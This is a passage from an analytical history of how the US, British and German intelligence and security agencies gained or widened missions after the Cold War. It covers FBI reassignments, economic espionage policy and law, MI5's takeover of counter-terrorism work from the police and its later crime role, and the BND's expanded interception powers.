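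### Did the missions stay constant?

The Aspin-Brown Commission found that the agencies' core missions had stayed "relatively constant", although their priorities had shifted substantially away from Cold War targets. It knew that many people thought the agencies were looking for work to justify their existence, but it disagreed.

The list of missions in the same chapter fits this finding only if "mission" is defined very broadly. Several of the commission's ten groups of missions, such as helping diplomats, monitoring treaties and supporting military operations, would suit almost any intelligence service at any time. But the particular tasks had changed a lot from Cold War work such as analysing Soviet tank divisions. The commission itself noted that American forces were going abroad much more often than during the Cold War, to places such as Somalia, Rwanda and Haiti, and for purposes such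 as preventing famine.

The commission also called terrorism, narcotics, proliferation and organised crime "newer missions", which seems to contradict its own finding. But it dated them to the previous ten years, starting around 1986. This supports the narrower claim that the end of the Cold War enlarged several missions the agencies already had, but not the idea that little had changed.

By 1996 the agencies were doing little with the most unusual subjects in Bush's review. The commission reported that they analysed environmental information only "on a limited basis", and it saw a legitimate role for them in world health as long as the work didn't take substantial resources. Much of the environmental work reused what the agencies already had, such as old satellite pictures that could help scientists measure deforestation. This weakens Kober's objection a little, because the departments may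 have asked for everything but didn't get it.

### The FBI's spare agents

The FBI dealt with the same problem by reassigning agents. In December 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *FBI May Shift Resources to Domestic Crime* reported that the bureau was studying a major change in how it used its agents, at the request of Attorney General William Barr, who had just made violent crime one of his top priorities. In January 1992 Barr announced that the FBI would move 300 agents from counterintelligence to violent crime, especially street gangs.

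The Associated Press' *FBI will focus attention on gangs* (1992) described this transfer of agents from counterintelligence as the largest reallocation of manpower in the bureau's history, though it involved only about 3 percent of the FBI's 10,350 agents. Nine of the reassigned agents went to Sacramento and 22 went to the Los Angeles region, where the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Reassigns 22 Agents to Gang Task Force* (1992) reported that local police welcomed the help. Barr (1992), in *Department of Justice Authorization for Fiscal Year 1993*, told senators that the 300 agents had gone to 39 cities to join 1,600 already working on violent crime. He had moved another 50 from counterintelligence to health-care fraud.

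Barr and the bureau both took credit for the transfer. Barr told the senators that the changing world had "allowed me to shift 300 FBI agents". In its official history, the FBI writes that it "responded as an agency", and adds that its director, William Sessions, had made violent crime a national priority in 1989. Both accounts could be true. The bureau had wanted to do more about violent crime for a few years, but Barr asked for the study and announced the result, so the transfer itself began on the political side.

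Violent crime was already a real problem before January 1992. The difference by then was that the FBI had agents to spare. The FBI recorded 597 violent crimes per 100,000 people in 1980 and 732 in 1990. Barr told the Los Angeles Times that violent crime had peaked in 1980 and then levelled off, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. States and cities were also responsible for handling more than 95 percent of violent offences.

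### Defining threats by issue

The FBI also changed what its remaining counterintelligence agents were looking for. During the Cold War, they had mostly chosen their targets by country. For example, they followed a Soviet diplomat in New York if he was probably a spy. In 1991 the bureau created the National Security Threat List on its own initiative, and the attorney general then approved it.

The FBI's *Awareness of National Security Issues and Response* explains that the threat list has two parts. The first is a classified list of countries whose spying poses a strategic threat to the United States. The second is a list of issues that agents can investigate whatever country is involved, so an ally's intelligence service could become a target if it stole American technology. There were seven issues at first, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the theft of critical technologies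 and the collection of companies' proprietary information. A later version had eight, with terrorism and attacks on information networks added.

This was a sensible response now that spying no longer came mainly from one bloc. It also made the bureau's counterintelligence work much harder to declare finished, because a country can be taken off a list when it stops being hostile, but somebody will probably always be trying to steal technology. The later version also had a final category for any foreign intelligence activity that the other seven didn't cover.

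The FBI widened its counterintelligence mission shortly before it gave up hundreds of the people who did that work. The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* describes what former officials thought of the result. In 1995 the CIA received Chinese documents suggesting that someone had stolen the design of an advanced American nuclear warhead. FBI headquarters sent agents to investigate at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, but local supervisors reassigned them to cases involving gangs and fugitives. In 2002 David Szady, the bureau's new head of counterintelligence, asked for 225 agents to be transferred back from criminal work.

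Szady and his colleagues are defending their own record, and they blame much of the trouble on Louis Freeh, who became FBI director in 1993 and broke up most of the supervisory staff at headquarters. The 1992 transfer was probably only a small part of it. But the transfer suggests that a government can cut too far when a threat recedes, especially if it thinks of the threat as one country.

### Immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026

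The FBI made a much larger shift, toward immigration work, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The Intercept's *FBI Redirected a Quarter of Staff to Target Immigrants* (2026) used bureau records to show that the number of employees working on immigration rose from 279 before he took office to 1,390 by 26 January and more than 6,500 by September. Of the FBI's 38,000 employees, 9,161 worked on immigration at some point in those months.

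These totals include people who spent only part of their time on immigration, and possibly staff who weren't agents. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which normally does this work, put the number at 2,840 out of 13,700 FBI agents, or about a fifth. The share was closer to a quarter in data that Senator Mark Warner obtained from the bureau, and according to the Daily Herald he counted only agents who spent at least half their time on immigration. Either way, the share was at least seven times as large as in 1992.

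The agents came from many kinds of work. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that in May 2025 the FBI ordered agents to scale back white-collar investigations and focus on immigration. About ten members of a domestic terrorism squad in Baltimore reportedly had to leave a case against a violent extremist group. A former prosecutor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the bureau had been watching a possible attacker around the clock until its director, Kash Patel, reassigned the agents. The former prosecutor spoke anonymously about a case that isn't public, so the account is difficult to check.

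Counterintelligence lost staff again. *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (Raw Story, October 2026) reported that squads in many field offices had fallen to as little as half strength. *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (Lucas, 2026) attributed the cuts to Trump's and Patel's focus on violent crime and immigration. The FBI told The Intercept that it continuously reassesses its resources and moves them according to need.

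In 1992 Barr could at least say that the old enemy had gone, but foreign spying was still a threat in 2025, and The Bulwark's sources thought Chinese espionage was becoming more aggressive. There is also little sign that the FBI was seeking a new mission, since the president set the priority and the White House proposed cutting the bureau's budget by more than $500 million while its agents did another agency's work. The bureau may lose some of its authority as a result. The House Intelligence Committee has approved a bill that would transfer the FBI's leading role in counterintelligence to the Director of National Intelligence.

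## What came of economic espionage as a mission?

In 1992 Gates was refusing to let the CIA steal secrets for American companies, and the FBI had just added the theft of secrets from American companies to its list of threats. People called both economic espionage, and often included the CIA's ordinary research on foreign economies, but the US government treated the three tasks differently.

### Analysing, protecting and stealing

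*Economic intelligence* is the collection and analysis of information about foreign economies, trade and technology for the government's own use. The CIA had done this for decades. *Government Spying for Commercial Gain*, Burton's study in the CIA's journal, cites a 1949 textbook in which Sherman Kent told intelligence services to watch for new crops, mines and industrial processes abroad. Kent meant this information for government policymakers and never mentioned helping companies.

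Protecting American companies from foreign spies is a job for counterintelligence, which the FBI leads inside the United States. By 1995 the FBI's programme of warning companies about foreign spies was more than twenty years old, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Economic Collection and Industrial Espionage* (1995).

*Economic espionage*, strictly defined, is stealing commercial secrets to benefit a state or its companies. The American government accepted analysis and protection as missions but refused to steal secrets for its own companies. The National Counterintelligence Center told Congress that such theft was "against US policy".

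For a long time this refusal was only a policy. In *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*, the law professor Samuel Rascoff finds no statute or executive order containing it before a directive President Obama issued in January 2014. The policy is also narrower than it sounds. American officials said that the NSA could not spy on the European aircraft maker Airbus and hand the results to Boeing, but could spy on European trade negotiators to help American ones, which might also benefit Boeing.

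### The case for spying for companies

The idea of spying for companies predates the end of the Cold War. Under President Nixon, an advisory board considered it as a response to Japanese carmakers and decided against it. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, wanted to try it but, as Rascoff recounts, gave up after what he described as a storm of protests from the agency's professionals.

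Turner returned to the idea after the Cold War. Kober quotes him asking the Senate intelligence committee, "If we spy for military security, why shouldn't we spy for economic security?" In the summer of 1992 the committee met company executives and intelligence experts to discuss whether the agencies should share information with American businesses. They disagreed about how far the CIA should go, but most accepted Turner's reasoning. Dan Glickman, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, said the decline of American industry probably put the country at more risk than the former Russian empire did.

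Other supporters pointed out that foreign governments were already engaged in economic espionage. Gates himself said that nearly 20 governments were gathering economic intelligence in ways that harmed American interests, and that some friendly intelligence services searched the briefcases of travelling businessmen. Michael Smith, a former trade negotiator, thought the United States should copy those governments.

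Turner's comparison with military spying leaves out an important difference. The government is the only customer for stolen plans for a Soviet missile, so nobody has to decide who gets them. A stolen design for a car engine is useful to several companies, and worth less to each of them if they all have it.

### Which company would get the secret?

After George Tenet led a White House review of the question in 1993, the Clinton administration kept the ban. In 2000, as CIA director, Tenet asked Congress whether the agency was supposed to help the corporate giants, the little guy or everyone. Burton expected the companies that got nothing to sue. Giving the secrets to all American companies would avoid the lawsuits, but it would be very expensive, and the secrets would be hard to protect. It was also unclear which companies were American. A multinational could pass the secrets to its divisions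 abroad, and the CIA might end up spying on a foreign branch of Ford.

Kober worried more about lobbying than bribery. If secrets were worth millions of dollars, companies would work hard to please intelligence officials, and the best-connected company would probably get more help than the most competitive one.

Rascoff doubts that fairness explains the refusal, because Boeing has no significant American competitor in its main business. His example works less well for the early 1990s, since McDonnell Douglas also made airliners until Boeing bought it in 1997. But he is right that some industries have only one plausible recipient, and the government chooses between companies whenever it awards a contract.

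He considers other explanations. One, from the law professor Jack Goldsmith, is that American companies have more secrets to lose than to gain, so the United States does best under a rule against this kind of theft. Another is the CIA's culture. Gates told business leaders in Detroit that one of his officers overseas was "prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company".

Good evidence supports the cultural explanation. Turner's staff objected to economic espionage in the 1970s, when the CIA had plenty of other work, and the CIA gave the same answer in 1992, when it no longer had plenty of other work. This fits Wilson's theory better than the view that the CIA would take any work on offer.

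### Was foreign competition a threat at all?

Kober's more basic objection was that a rich, democratic competitor is not a danger to the United States. If foreign taxpayers wanted to subsidise goods for American consumers, he wrote, Americans should "take the money and run". He also doubted that the CIA could predict foreign markets, since as late as 1989 it had estimated the Soviet economy at two-thirds the size of the American one, which would have made it larger than Japan's.

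This is a strong argument against treating Japanese cars as a security problem, but a weaker one against treating theft that way. Buyers benefit from a subsidised car, but a company that expects rivals to steal its designs has less reason to pay for research. Kober thought companies could often deal with theft in civil proceedings, citing Fujitsu, which agreed in 1988 to pay IBM hundreds of millions of dollars for using its technology without permission. Civil proceedings are much less useful when the thief is a foreign intelligence service. Kober accepted that the FBI should handle such cases where they existed, though he noted that in 1990 Senator Bill Bradley had asked the director of central intelligence for evidence and had not received any.

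Burton agreed that spying for companies was a bad idea. He argued that it would cost a lot and might not work, since the Soviet Union had stolen Western industrial secrets for decades and still fallen behind. He thought the most important problem might be that it could turn commercial rivalry between countries into real conflict, and he proposed international agreements against such spying. He also wrote that the question was "not simply a search for new missions", but he was writing in a CIA publication and wasn't a neutral judge of that, though his conclusion did go against the agency's interest in a larger budget.

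### What the analysts added

The CIA continued its economic analysis, and the departments seemed to want a lot of it, since Gates had classed 40 percent of new requests as economic. Intelligence analysts told the Aspin-Brown Commission that about 95 percent of economic analysis came from open sources, such as published statistics. According to *The Role of Intelligence*, policymakers could use the same sources and often had better economists, and some complained that the CIA's work added little to what they knew. The commission wanted to keep the mission but thought the agencies might be able to do less of it.

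The other 5 percent may still have been important, because a single secret report about a closed economy could matter more than volumes of public statistics. But the government didn't need an intelligence agency to produce most of the public information.

The agencies probably had more effect when they found foreign companies paying bribes. They told the departments of State and Commerce, which could then complain to the government concerned. *Economic Intelligence in the Post-Cold War Era*, a student paper by Gregory (1997), describes how the CIA found in 1993 that France had bribed officials in Brazil over a $1.4 billion radar contract. The State Department complained, and Brazil gave the contract to the American company Raytheon. The CIA reportedly counted 51 such cases in 1994, involving contracts worth $28 billion. That figure is the total value of the contracts, not what American companies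 gained, and the CIA had an interest in reporting a large number.

Raytheon never saw the secret report, so the government could say it had not spied for a company. But Raytheon's European competitors were unlikely to care much about the distinction. The commission acknowledged that several friendly governments had complained.

### The Paris affair

In February 1995 France accused five Americans of spying and asked them to leave. The Independent reported that four were diplomats, one believed to be the CIA's Paris station chief, and that the French suspected them of trying to recruit officials for political and economic information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* (1995), the French had first identified a part-time CIA contract employee, then followed her to four CIA officers working from the embassy. CIA headquarters had been reluctant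 to use her again after problems in earlier operations, but the station chief had overruled it.

The Americans were reportedly trying to learn how far France would go in trade talks on television and telecommunications. France wanted to limit imports of American programmes into Europe. If the newspaper's sources were right, the information was for American negotiators, so the operation was economic intelligence and within the rules, although the newspaper described it as "spying for Hollywood".

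The mistake still did serious harm. The CIA suspended nearly all its operations in France, which had been a useful place to watch terrorists and arms smugglers. The French may also have warned the German and Italian services. A new mission of doubtful value therefore interfered with several others that almost everyone agreed were important.

French politics explains some of the publicity. Prime Minister Édouard Balladur was running for president and in trouble over illegal wiretaps, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy Case Reveals New Twist In French Resistance to US* called the timing perfect for him. The newspaper's *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans* traced a deeper grievance to several billion dollars in contracts that France had lost because of American spying. Two years earlier, French officials had dismissed complaints about French spies as the work of an American intelligence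 community looking for new enemies, according to the newspaper's *French Riled by US Claims Of Industrial Espionage*.

### ECHELON

Europeans also suspected that the United States was breaking its own rule through ECHELON, a network it ran with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to intercept satellite communications around the world. In July 2000 the European Parliament set up a committee to investigate, and the German member Gerhard Schmid presented the results a year later in *Report on the existence of a global system* (2001). Parliament adopted a resolution on ECHELON on 5 September 2001 by 367 votes to 154, with 34 abstentions (European Parliament, *Echelon interception system*, 2001).

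The committee concluded that the network's existence was "no longer in doubt" and that it intercepted private and commercial messages. But the committee could not substantiate any case in which the network had helped a company win business. Schmid also explained that satellites were a poor way to steal commercial secrets, because companies keep most of their valuable data in their own offices, so a thief usually needs an employee or access to the computers. Interception is most useful when a company sends secrets abroad, for example when its negotiators consult head office about a big contract.

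His list of cases from the press shows how hard it was to settle the question from outside. In 1994 the NSA reportedly intercepted faxes and calls between Airbus and Saudi Arabia's national airline about a $6 billion order. In one account, it passed the information to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, which would have broken the American rule. In another, it found that Airbus was offering bribes, which the rule allowed it to report. McDonnell Douglas won the order in both accounts, so the result doesn't show which is true.

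Schmid made at least one mistake in the other direction. He read the Aspin-Brown Commission's 5 percent figure as the share of secretly gathered intelligence that the United States used for economic purposes, but the commission meant the share of economic analysis that came from secret sources.

### The FBI's 800 cases

Meanwhile, the FBI was asking for more power to catch foreign spies. It had started an Economic Counterintelligence Program in 1994. In February 1996, its director, Louis Freeh, told the Senate that investigations had doubled since then and that 23 countries were involved (Freeh 1996, *Economic Espionage*). The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Seeks New Laws to Fight Economic Spying* put the number of investigations at 800.

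The doubling is poor evidence that spying had doubled, because an agency that assigns more people to look for a crime will generally find more of it. Freeh himself said the increase was "primarily due to recent changes in the FBI's counterintelligence program" and the resources behind it.

Nobody knew how much money American companies were losing, either. Freeh admitted that neither the FBI nor the intelligence agencies had measured it systematically, then listed some estimates. A survey of companies put losses from all kinds of commercial espionage at about $1.7 billion in 1991–92. A law journal gave an estimate of nearly $100 billion a year from foreign economic espionage alone, which it attributed to a White House office. The second figure is almost sixty times the first, although it covers only part of the problem. Schmid later warned that security firms and counterintelligence services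 had reasons to prefer high estimates, and cited an accountants' study that traced only 7 percent of industrial espionage to secret services and 39 percent to competitors.

Economic espionage was still a real problem. On the day Freeh testified, the General Accounting Office told Congress in *Economic Espionage* (1996) that some close allies were actively seeking American defence technology through unauthorised means. The allies could use it in their own weapons and then sell those weapons abroad.

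In a report the previous year, the National Counterintelligence Center had offered Congress several options, including more money for investigators and a new federal law. It also suggested that the government "institutionalize the concept that economic security is an integral part of national security". This looks very much like securitization, with the agencies that would get the work helping to make the argument. But the agencies were not alone in making it, since Congress had ordered the report and presidents had been linking the economy with national security since 1990.

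### The Economic Espionage Act

The best argument for a new law was that existing laws were poorly suited to the theft of information. The federal law against moving stolen property covered "goods, wares, or merchandise", and courts did not count information as any of these. In one of Freeh's examples, consultants who had worked for a large American company were selling its technology to a foreign power. A federal prosecutor refused to let the FBI arrange secret recordings because he thought the sale was merely competitive business practice. In another, an American prosecutor declined to charge a man who had paid employees for details of their company's bid on a construction project, although Britain sent two other people to prison over the same project.

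These cases are better evidence than the 800 investigations because they show the government failing to punish conduct it had already found. Some of Freeh's other examples did not involve foreign spies. In one, two men tried to sell a missile maker's bid to a rival, and both companies were American.

President Clinton signed the Economic Espionage Act on 11 October 1996. It made it a crime to steal a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The maximum penalty was 15 years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a person, and a $10 million fine for an organisation. Congress raised the maximum fines in 2013, to $5 million for a person. The act also created a separate offence for ordinary commercial theft of trade secrets, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, which applies even if no foreigner is involved.

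Prosecutors have used the ordinary trade-secret offence much more often than the one involving foreign governments. The FBI had argued for the law largely by describing foreign spies, but the mandate it received also covered disputes between American companies. The broader mandate was probably useful, since a stolen formula does the same damage to its owner whoever buys it. It is also an example of *mission creep*, the gradual spread of an agency's work beyond its original purpose, although in this case Congress approved it.

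### What later theft showed

Prosecutors were slow to win convictions for spying on behalf of a foreign government. They obtained a few guilty pleas but did not win a trial on that charge until 2009, when a judge convicted Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer who had collected documents about the space shuttle for China. His Chinese contacts had been sending him requests since 1979, which suggests the problem already existed while the FBI was mostly watching Soviet spies. The small number of convictions doesn't show that the other investigations were unfounded, because a foreign government's role is hard to prove in court without revealing secrets, and companies often prefer to keep quiet.

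The evidence became stronger as China's industries grew. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. China agreed in 2015 not to support hacking to steal commercial secrets, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed the same rule that November. Rascoff wrote soon afterwards that it was still unclear whether China would comply. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation, and he received 20 years in prison. In January 2026 another jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential files about the company's AI systems. The economic espionage charge required prosecutors to show that he meant to benefit China, but not that China had ordered the theft.

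The government also made serious mistakes in pursuing this threat. The Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018, and several of its cases against university researchers collapsed. Many of those cases were about undeclared foreign funding, not stolen secrets. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects.

The FBI's task of protecting companies therefore proved necessary, though not quite for the reasons people gave in the 1990s. In 1997 Gregory named Russia, Japan and France as the three chief offenders, and left out China. Officials were right that governments would steal commercial technology, but the alarm about allies poorly predicted where the most serious cases would come from. Congress might well have closed the programme after ten years if it had looked only at the number of convictions. But an agency can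 always say that a mission may prove useful one day, so the later cases are a better argument for keeping some experienced investigators than for believing the 1996 estimates.

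## How did European intelligence services gain new duties?

After the Cold War, American agencies mostly expanded work they were already doing. MI5's best prospect for new work was a job the police were responsible for. Germany's BND had been watching drug smugglers and arms dealers for years, but it needed a new law before it could search Germans' international calls and faxes for information about them.

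### How MI5 took over from the police

MI5 admitted early on that its old work was disappearing. *Since the Cold War*, a page by the historian Christopher Andrew on MI5's website, quotes its report to the home secretary, the minister in charge of both MI5 and the police. The report said that between 1989 and 1991, subversion had "reached a new low" and the espionage threat from some countries, though not from Russia, had "all but disappeared". Subversion meant attempts to undermine parliamentary democracy from within, and MI5 had mostly looked for it among communists. In 1992 it stopped keeping records on ordinary members of subversive organisations. This is some evidence against inertia, although MI5 could be candid without much risk because it had another target in mind.

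That target was the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. MI5 already led intelligence work against the IRA overseas and against all other terrorism in Great Britain. But the Special Branch of the Metropolitan Police, London's police force, led intelligence work against the IRA in Great Britain. It had held that role since Irish republicans bombed London in the 1880s.

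IRA attacks in Britain were increasing just as MI5's other work declined. By Andrew's count, the IRA attacked there on no more than four days in any year from 1977 to 1989, but on 19 days in 1990 and a record 47 in 1992. On 7 February 1991 an IRA mortar bomb exploded on the lawn behind 10 Downing Street during a cabinet meeting. The prime minister, John Major, heard afterwards that it could have killed half the cabinet if it had landed ten feet closer.

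The danger was real and growing, but that doesn't settle which agency should have led the work against it. Sir Christopher Curwen, a former head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, reviewed the question in 1990 and 1991. According to Hansard (1992), the official record of parliamentary debates, Labour's Barry Sheerman told the House of Commons that Curwen had decided both times against giving MI5 more than a limited and subordinate role. The home secretary, Kenneth Clarke, didn't dispute this, but said that a more recent report had re-examined the issue.

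MI5 kept asking for the lead role against terrorism. *Security Service Tries to Expand Its Role* (Jenkins, 1992), citing a newspaper story from that February, reported that Stella Rimington, who was about to become MI5's director general, was pressing ministers for it. A senior police officer predicted, "If they get terrorism, drugs will be next."

The police had good arguments as well as an interest in keeping the job. MI5 officers couldn't arrest anyone and had little experience of preparing evidence for court. *Security Service Wins Battle Against Police* (Jenkins, 1992) reports that during the Gulf War the government used information from MI5's files to detain many Iraqis living in Britain as supposed supporters of Saddam Hussein, and some of them turned out to be long-standing opponents of his regime. MI5 replied that the police were bad at catching terrorists on the mainland.

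According to *Military Intelligence & NI*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, both sides may have leaked documents to help their case. In April 1992 someone sent the Irish Times the minutes of a private police meeting, which apparently showed that the police had little intelligence on an IRA firebombing campaign in northern England.

On 10 April, the day after a general election, an IRA bomb wrecked part of London's financial district. Clarke announced on 8 May that MI5 would take over the lead. A senior member of Parliament told The Christian Science Monitor that the bombing had triggered this decision (*British Spy-Catchers Set Sights on Domestic Terrorism*).

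Andrew dates this announcement to 8 May 1991 and the handover to 1 October 1991, but both dates are a year too early. Hansard dates Clarke's statement to 8 May 1992, about four weeks after he became home secretary, and his successor later told Parliament that MI5 had held the lead since 1992. If Andrew has the day and month right, the handover took place on 1 October 1992. The year matters because Andrew's dates would put the handover before the Soviet Union dissolved. The police would also have had the lead for the first nine months of 1992, so that year's 47 attack days are weak evidence of how well MI5 did the job.

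Clarke called the old arrangement "an accident of history" and said that MI5 now had resources to spare, "for reasons that everyone will understand". One of his officials told The Christian Science Monitor that the government was using a peace dividend from the end of the Cold War. Unusually for a peace dividend, the spare staff stayed in MI5. Clarke also promised that Special Branch would lose neither people nor money. More effort against the IRA made sense when attacks were rising, but the new arrangement also spared both agencies a cut.

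When the Labour MP Tony Banks asked whether the Metropolitan Police had agreed willingly, Clarke answered only that everyone agreed they had to work together. Senior officers privately told the Monitor that they were intensely disappointed. MI5 needed no new law to take over this large mission, because its mandate under the Security Service Act of 1989 already named terrorism as a threat to national security.

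### From the IRA to organised crime

Clarke at first ruled out the move into drug investigations that the police had predicted. In February 1993 he told Parliament that drug trafficking and organised crime were not on a scale that threatened national security, so MI5 had no role in investigating them and, "contrary to recent press allegations", was not seeking one (Hansard, 1993). He also wrote to Tony Blair, then Labour's home affairs spokesman, that crime was most unlikely ever to become such a threat.

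The IRA announced a ceasefire on 31 August 1994, less than two years after MI5 had taken over the work against it. Statewatch's *Turf war* describes how Rimington then argued that MI5 should help fight crime. MI5's main rival for this work was the National Criminal Intelligence Service (NCIS), which the police had used since 1992 to pool information about serious criminals. A senior police officer asked, "Why are we being offered this now?" He pointed out that drugs had been a huge problem for years, and said that peace in Northern Ireland would make MI5's budget very hard to justify. Statewatch was critical of MI5 and the officer belonged to a rival organisation, but his point about the timing is a good one.

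The government still seemed reluctant in the spring of 1995. On 16 May, the home secretary, Michael Howard, said it had "no plans to amend" the 1989 act (Hansard, 1995). But he was willing to consider proposals for MI5 to support the police against serious crime, if it had the resources and someone could identify a useful role within its existing functions. On 13 October, Major told the Conservative Party conference that MI5 would join the fight against organised crime.

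Crime had not met Clarke's test in the meantime. A parliamentary committee reported in July 1995 that organised crime was a cause for concern but did not yet justify substantial inroads into people's freedom from state intrusion. When the bill came before the Commons in January 1996, Labour's Jack Straw supported it in principle, though he thought organised crime did not yet threaten the country's security (Hansard, 1996). Howard himself spoke of criminals who did not "necessarily pose a threat to national security" but could still do serious damage to society.

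Securitization theory fits this case poorly. Under the 1989 act, the government could have claimed that drug gangs had become a threat to national security, which is roughly what Buzan and colleagues would expect. Instead, it asked Parliament to give MI5 a separate crime function. Howard called organised crime one of the greatest threats the country faced, but with a separate function he didn't have to show that it threatened national security.

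### What to do with spare capacity

MI5 had about 2,000 staff by then, and the Labour MP Chris Mullin asked Howard whether it was "running out of threats" and needed a new one to avoid cuts. Howard replied that there were still far too many threats, but that if MI5 did have spare resources, the country should use them against organised crime. He presented the change as part of a tradition in which MI5 had moved from German spies to Bolsheviks, then to fascists, communists and terrorists. Rupert Allason, a Conservative MP, objected that until 1989 MI5's role had been limited to direct threats to the realm, such as espionage and sabotage. He thought the bill took MI5 into the criminal justice system, perhaps an even greater change than the one in 1989.

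Baroness Hilton, who had spent 34 years in the police, made a simpler proposal in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1996). She said that MI5 had no special skills that the police lacked, and that the government should transfer any spare MI5 resources to the police. Lord Rodgers had suggested much the same the previous November.

This tested the government's reasoning, because a transfer would have strengthened the fight against crime without giving MI5 a new mission. The government answered that MI5 was unusually good at infiltrating hostile organisations and gathering intelligence on them over many years. The parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services agreed that MI5 had distinctive skills. In practice the two sides were closer than the debate suggests, since MI5 lent some staff to the NCIS.

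By the time the Lords debated the bill in May 1996, the IRA was bombing again and MI5 had much less spare capacity. Baroness Blatch, the minister in charge of the bill, said that terrorism would remain MI5's top priority and that it would devote few resources to crime at first. Mission-seeking alone doesn't explain well why the government still went ahead, because MI5 no longer needed the work so badly. But the government wasn't promising much help against crime either. For the moment, the bill mostly provided what Blatch called an "option" to use MI5's skills.

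### What the Security Service Act allowed

The UK Parliament's *Security Service Act 1996*, which became law on 18 July 1996, gave MI5 the new function of acting "in support of" the police and other law enforcement agencies in preventing and detecting serious crime. The original bill mentioned only support for the prevention and detection of serious crime, without naming the police. The oversight committee had warned that MI5 largely chose its own tasks and that the law needed to make its supporting role very clear. The government changed the wording while the bill was in the Commons.

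The act also required MI5 to agree with a serving or former police chief on how to coordinate its crime work. The home secretary chose the head of the NCIS, which MI5 had reportedly wanted to replace, for this role. Statewatch (1996) reported that the act came into effect on 14 October. MI5 therefore began its crime work in support of the police, and had to pay for it from its existing budget.

Howard told the Commons that MI5 was getting no new powers, only the ability to use its existing ones in a new field. He was right about arrests, which remained a matter for the police, but he understated the change to property warrants. A secretary of state signs these warrants, which let officers enter a building to search it or plant a microphone. A 1994 law had given MI6 and GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, a role against serious crime, but did not allow warrants for that purpose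 on property in Britain. The 1996 act lifted the restriction for MI5. The police also planted microphones, but they relied on Home Office guidelines because no statute covered the practice. For a time, MI5 therefore had clearer legal authority to bug criminals than the police forces it was meant to support.

People who thought MI5 had treated them unfairly had little chance of redress. If police and MI5 officers broke into the wrong house during a joint operation, an independent authority could investigate the police officers, but complaints about the MI5 officers went to a tribunal that met in secret. Lord Allen of Abbeydale told the Lords that 187 people had complained in the previous five years and that none had succeeded.

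Allen also objected to the definition of serious crime, or rather to where it was missing. The clause that gave MI5 its new function didn't define the term at all. The clause on property warrants did, in two parts. The conduct had to be a criminal offence, and it also had to meet at least one of these tests:

- It involved violence, brought substantial financial gain or was "conduct by a large number of persons in pursuit of a common purpose".
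- An adult with no previous convictions could reasonably expect at least three years in prison for it.

Allen said that the test of large numbers could cover the protesters against the Newbury bypass, a new road in southern England. His objection depends on the rule that conduct had to meet only one of the tests. A lawful march would not qualify, because nobody would be committing an offence. But if a crowd committed an offence by trespassing on a building site, its size and common purpose could be enough for a warrant, however light the likely sentence.

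Ministers answered that the definition came from a 1985 law on telephone tapping, where it had worked well. They feared that a narrower one would help guilty people escape on a technicality, because MI5 often couldn't know at the start of an investigation how organised a crime was. Organised crime also had no legal definition, and the NCIS's working definition ran to more than 500 words. These are reasonable arguments for a broad definition, but they don't explain why large numbers alone should make a minor offence serious.

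Blatch promised that MI5 would pursue drug traffickers, money launderers and racketeers. Allen was describing what the law permitted, not accusing MI5 of planning to spy on road protesters. Still, the worry was plausible, because Statewatch had cited a report in 1992 that Rimington hoped to work on the animal liberation movement as well as drugs and fraud.

### The BND's wider net

Pütter writes in *Die Dienste der Bundesrepublik* (2009) that the end of the Cold War caused only a short crisis for the West German intelligence services before they found new tasks. But some tasks of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, predated the end of the Cold War. The government told parliament in *Tätigkeitsgebiet des Bundesnachrichtendienstes* (Bundestag, 1992) that the BND had watched the international arms trade since it was founded and drug trafficking since the early 1980s, and that it had set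 up a section for terrorism in 1978 and one for drugs in February 1991.

According to a newspaper report quoted in the questions that prompted this answer, the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, had wanted Germany's domestic intelligence service to help with the drug work, but others rejected the idea on constitutional grounds. The governing parties reportedly agreed to use the BND because it already had people abroad. The government said it had no plans to give the BND police work.

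Two years later the governing parties brought in a law that moved the BND closer to it. The change concerned *strategic interception*, which means searching a large number of international communications for particular terms instead of tapping a named suspect. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgement of the First Senate of 14 July 1999* (1999), in which Germany's constitutional court reviewed the law, explains how the rules changed. Since 1968 the BND had been able to use this method only to detect the danger of an armed attack on the country, which in practice meant listening for signs of war from the Warsaw Pact. The 1994 law added five more purposes:

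- international terrorist attacks on Germany
- the spread of weapons of war and illegal trade in arms
- drug smuggling into Germany
- counterfeiting abroad
- money laundering connected with arms, drugs or counterfeiting

For these new purposes, the BND could search only wireless traffic, such as calls that travelled by satellite, but it was no longer limited to the territory of one enemy. Previously the government could not normally use what the BND overheard against the people concerned, but the law now required the BND to give police, prosecutors and other agencies any data they needed to deal with a list of crimes.

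Manfred Kanther, by then the interior minister, had wanted the law to go further. His first draft would have let the BND take part in criminal investigations when a prosecutor asked, according to FECL's *New Law on 'Fight Against Crime'* (1994), a report in a civil liberties newsletter. The opposition Social Democrats had this provision removed. On the day parliament passed the compromise, Kanther said he wanted a second law to give the domestic intelligence service a role in fighting crime too.

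### What the interception produced

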